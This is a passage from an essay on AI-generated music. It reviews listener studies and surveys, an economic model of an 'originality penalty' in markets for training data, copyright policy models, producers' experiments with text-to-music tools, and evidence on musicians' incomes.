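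Similar songs are presumably easier to tell apart because a listener who compares two pop songs can concentrate on the voice, whereas one who compares a metal song with a pop song notices the difference in genre. Listeners often mentioned vocals and lyrics when they explained their choices. Even 66% overstates their success, because in 43% of all answers they said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell.

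In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one real one failed to tell the AI music from the human music. Someone who labelled each song at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time. The 3% success rate is so far below this that the choice of songs or the scoring must have made the test unusually hard.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played excerpts from 76 generated pieces to 178 people. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group to expect both human and AI music, and had it rate each piece from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". The best predictor of how much people liked the music was their general attitude towards AI.

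A correlation of 0.78 between liking and perceived humanness would be strong, with one rating accounting for about 61% of the variation in the other. But it wouldn't show that people like music because it sounds human. They might assume a human made a piece because they like it, or a clear recording and a good tune might raise both ratings. The researchers randomly assigned what people were told, but not how human a piece sounded. To test for a cause, they could change one feature of a song, such as the voice, and keep the rest the same.

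The difference matters for cultural development. If people liked music because it sounded human, they would tend to reward imitation and reject sounds that only a machine would make. But if people call music human because they already like it, they could still come to like a strange machine sound, as they did with distorted guitars.

Experiments that change only what listeners believe give better evidence about the effect of labels. In one that Stammer and colleagues review, people rated identical piano performances lower when they thought AI was playing. Another found a similar effect for classical music but not for electronic music, and several found no consistent bias. An openly machine-made style may therefore be more likely to catch on in electronic music.

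Surveys suggest that people are wary of AI music. Of the 9,000 people in eight countries who answered Deezer's 2026 survey, 67% thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music, and 80% wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks. But 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity. The American data company Luminate found that interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025, though about a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Survey answers may not predict what people play. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it has a commercial interest in demand for labels.

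A Duke University team led by Richard So and Emily Wenger is collecting data on whether artists' popularity changes after Spotify labels their music as AI, according to Duke Today's *What Happens to Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026). The team has not reported results. Students on the team also want to know whether AI artists change their music to evade detection and whether human artists change theirs to avoid a false label. Human artists whom Spotify mislabels as AI could be especially informative, because their music stays the same while listeners' beliefs about it change.

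### Why a market for training data might penalize originality

Musicians could in principle earn money by selling their work to AI companies. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model such a market with many creators and a single AI company. The game has three steps:

1. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort.
2. Each creator decides how much effort to put in.
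3. The company buys the works, trains a model on them and earns more the more precise the model is.

The model treats each work as an attempt to hit a target X, the best possible response to a user's request. Creator i's work is

sᵢ = X + εᵢ + βᵢη

where εᵢ is the creator's own error, which tends to shrink with effort, η is a trend or bias that creators share, and βᵢ measures how closely this creator follows it. An innovator has a β near zero, while an imitator has a high one.

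In the basic model, payments from the company are the only income, so nobody makes any effort if the company can take everything for free. Real musicians also earn money from concerts and record sales, and many play for pleasure.

Even strong property rights don't solve the problem. Suppose that h units of effort cost an innovator h²/2, and that each unit is worth 1 to the company. If the company pays p per unit, the innovator supplies p units and receives p². The company's profit is p − p², which is highest when p is 0.5. Society would do best with 1 unit of effort, beyond which more effort would cost the innovator more than it was worth. The company stops at half of that because it would have to pay a higher price on every unit it buys.

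Imitators lose less than the innovator. Their works share the same trend, so the first few are useful but later ones add little. If the company buys less from imitators, the value of the next work rises quickly, and further cuts soon stop being profitable. In a very large market of identical imitators, each supplies about 79% of the ideal effort, compared with 50% for the innovator. Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty".

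The name is easy to misread, because innovators can still earn more than imitators. If the ideal effort were 10 for an innovator and 2 for an imitator, these percentages would give about 5 and 1.6. The innovator would still work more and get a higher price, but the market would waste more of the innovator's potential contribution than of the imitator's. Competition between AI companies for the same works would presumably reduce this waste.

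In the long-run version of the model, the company pays everyone the same price because it can't easily tell original from imitative work when it buys in bulk. As the AI improves, imitators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike, so the company values it less. Once an imitator's extra work is worth almost nothing, the price can't exceed

1 / (1 + number of imitators per innovator)

where 1 is the most that a unit of an innovator's effort can be worth. With one imitator per innovator the limit is 0.5, and with nine it is 0.1. Innovators who can earn more elsewhere may then leave. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision", since a good model helps to drive away the people it needs.

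If all the innovators leave, the model's precision can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much work the imitators produce. Much of this limit comes from the imitators' shared bias rather than from AI, because averaging many works with the same bias doesn't remove it. For example, if the variance of the shared trend and the imitators' β are both 1, the ceiling is 1 even when nobody uses AI. If each unit of the model's precision also adds one unit to the uncertainty about that bias, the ceiling falls to about 0.62.

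Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the innovators wouldn't leave if the company could pay them separately. A good measure of originality would therefore help, but audits have found existing measures unreliable for music. They propose an intermediary, similar to the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, that would bargain for all creators and pay each according to their contribution. This assumes that the intermediary knows what each creator contributed.

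The model is hard to apply to art because it assumes a target, X. Every departure from X is an error, and an innovator is someone whose errors are independent of everybody else's. That describes a doctor who gives an independent second opinion better than a composer who writes something nobody asked for. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the penalty would also apply to originality that doesn't improve accuracy, but they did not model that case.

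### When free training helps

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans examines when AI companies should be allowed to train on works without paying. In his economic model, copyright protection makes society better off when AI models are small enough that their developers can negotiate with the owners of the works. Large models use too many works for that to be practical, so whether protection benefits society depends on how much AI harms the original creators and how much its quality depends on their work.

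Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, study how creation and AI development affect each other over time. Free use of training data can benefit everyone, including creators, when the data is abundant, but it can hurt both creators and consumers when the data is scarce.

For music, this suggests that letting AI systems train on recordings without paying for them threatens new styles more than common ones. A system can learn from millions of conventional pop songs, but a new style has only a handful of recordings. A payment rule based on Liang and Lu's test of dependence might help the inventors of a new style, since a system could not easily produce it without their work.

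### Whether cheap music could help unusual musicians

The economic models mostly concern incentives to make an effort, but AI also makes it easier to try things out. In *AI-Assisted Music Production*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2025) gave 17 music producers an hour to make a piece with an open text-to-music model. The results often differed from what the producers had in mind. Some found this frustrating, but one said the tool had "redefined my project", and another discovered "a very new direction of experimental music" by altering the generated samples.

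A new style might begin this way, when someone notices that a wrong result sounds good. However, nobody compared the music with earlier work or with what the producers would have made without AI. Sixteen of the 17 producers would use the tool when looking for ideas and 11 thought it suitable for experimental production, but only three thought its output suitable for direct listening. Some worried that it would make music more alike, and one found that it did badly with ethnic genres.

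More experiments don't guarantee proportionally more discoveries. In a study by Zhou, Lee and Gu, digital artists made many more pictures with AI but found only slightly more new subjects.

A flood of generic music might also make unusual human music more attractive. Many people praised the masked duo from Quebec because they thought AI could never have made its music. In Nakamura and Kaneko's model, listeners who value novelty respond this way.

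The market data so far show demand for human music, but not necessarily for unusual music. In Deezer's survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully generated tracks, but someone using such a filter might still listen to conventional songs by people. Listeners also have to find unusual musicians among tens of thousands of new tracks a day, so filters and human curators might help those musicians more than the volume of new music does.

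### What has happened to musicians' incomes

Forecasts of large losses are easier to find than measurements. A study for CISAC, an international body representing authors' and composers' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or up to €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Figures from Deezer, which took part in the study, suggest that the direct loss from streaming is still much smaller, because AI tracks get only 1–3% of streams and Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

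Musicians could lose more income outside streaming. Fifteen of the 17 producers in Ronchini's study thought generated music was suitable as background for games and online videos. Composers who write such music could lose commissions even if the streaming charts didn't change. If they use that income to fund more adventurous work, they would produce less of that work too.

Evidence that AI weakens incentives to produce original work comes mainly from studies of text. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after chatbots became popular. They also cite a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries drew readers away from publishers. Both findings fit the prediction that people contribute less when AI answers replace their work. But they may not apply to music, because many listeners say they care who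 made a song, while a programmer may not care where an answer comes from.

Output figures suggest the opposite, at least for people who adopt AI. The artists in Zhou and Lee's study posted more pictures after adopting it. Casini and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 35% of members of the German and French music rights societies GEMA and SACEM had used AI in their work. Among members under 35, the share was 51%. Neither figure measures how many musicians gave up. To test for an originality penalty, researchers would have to track the incomes and output of unusual and conventional musicians separately, but streaming totals combine the two groups.
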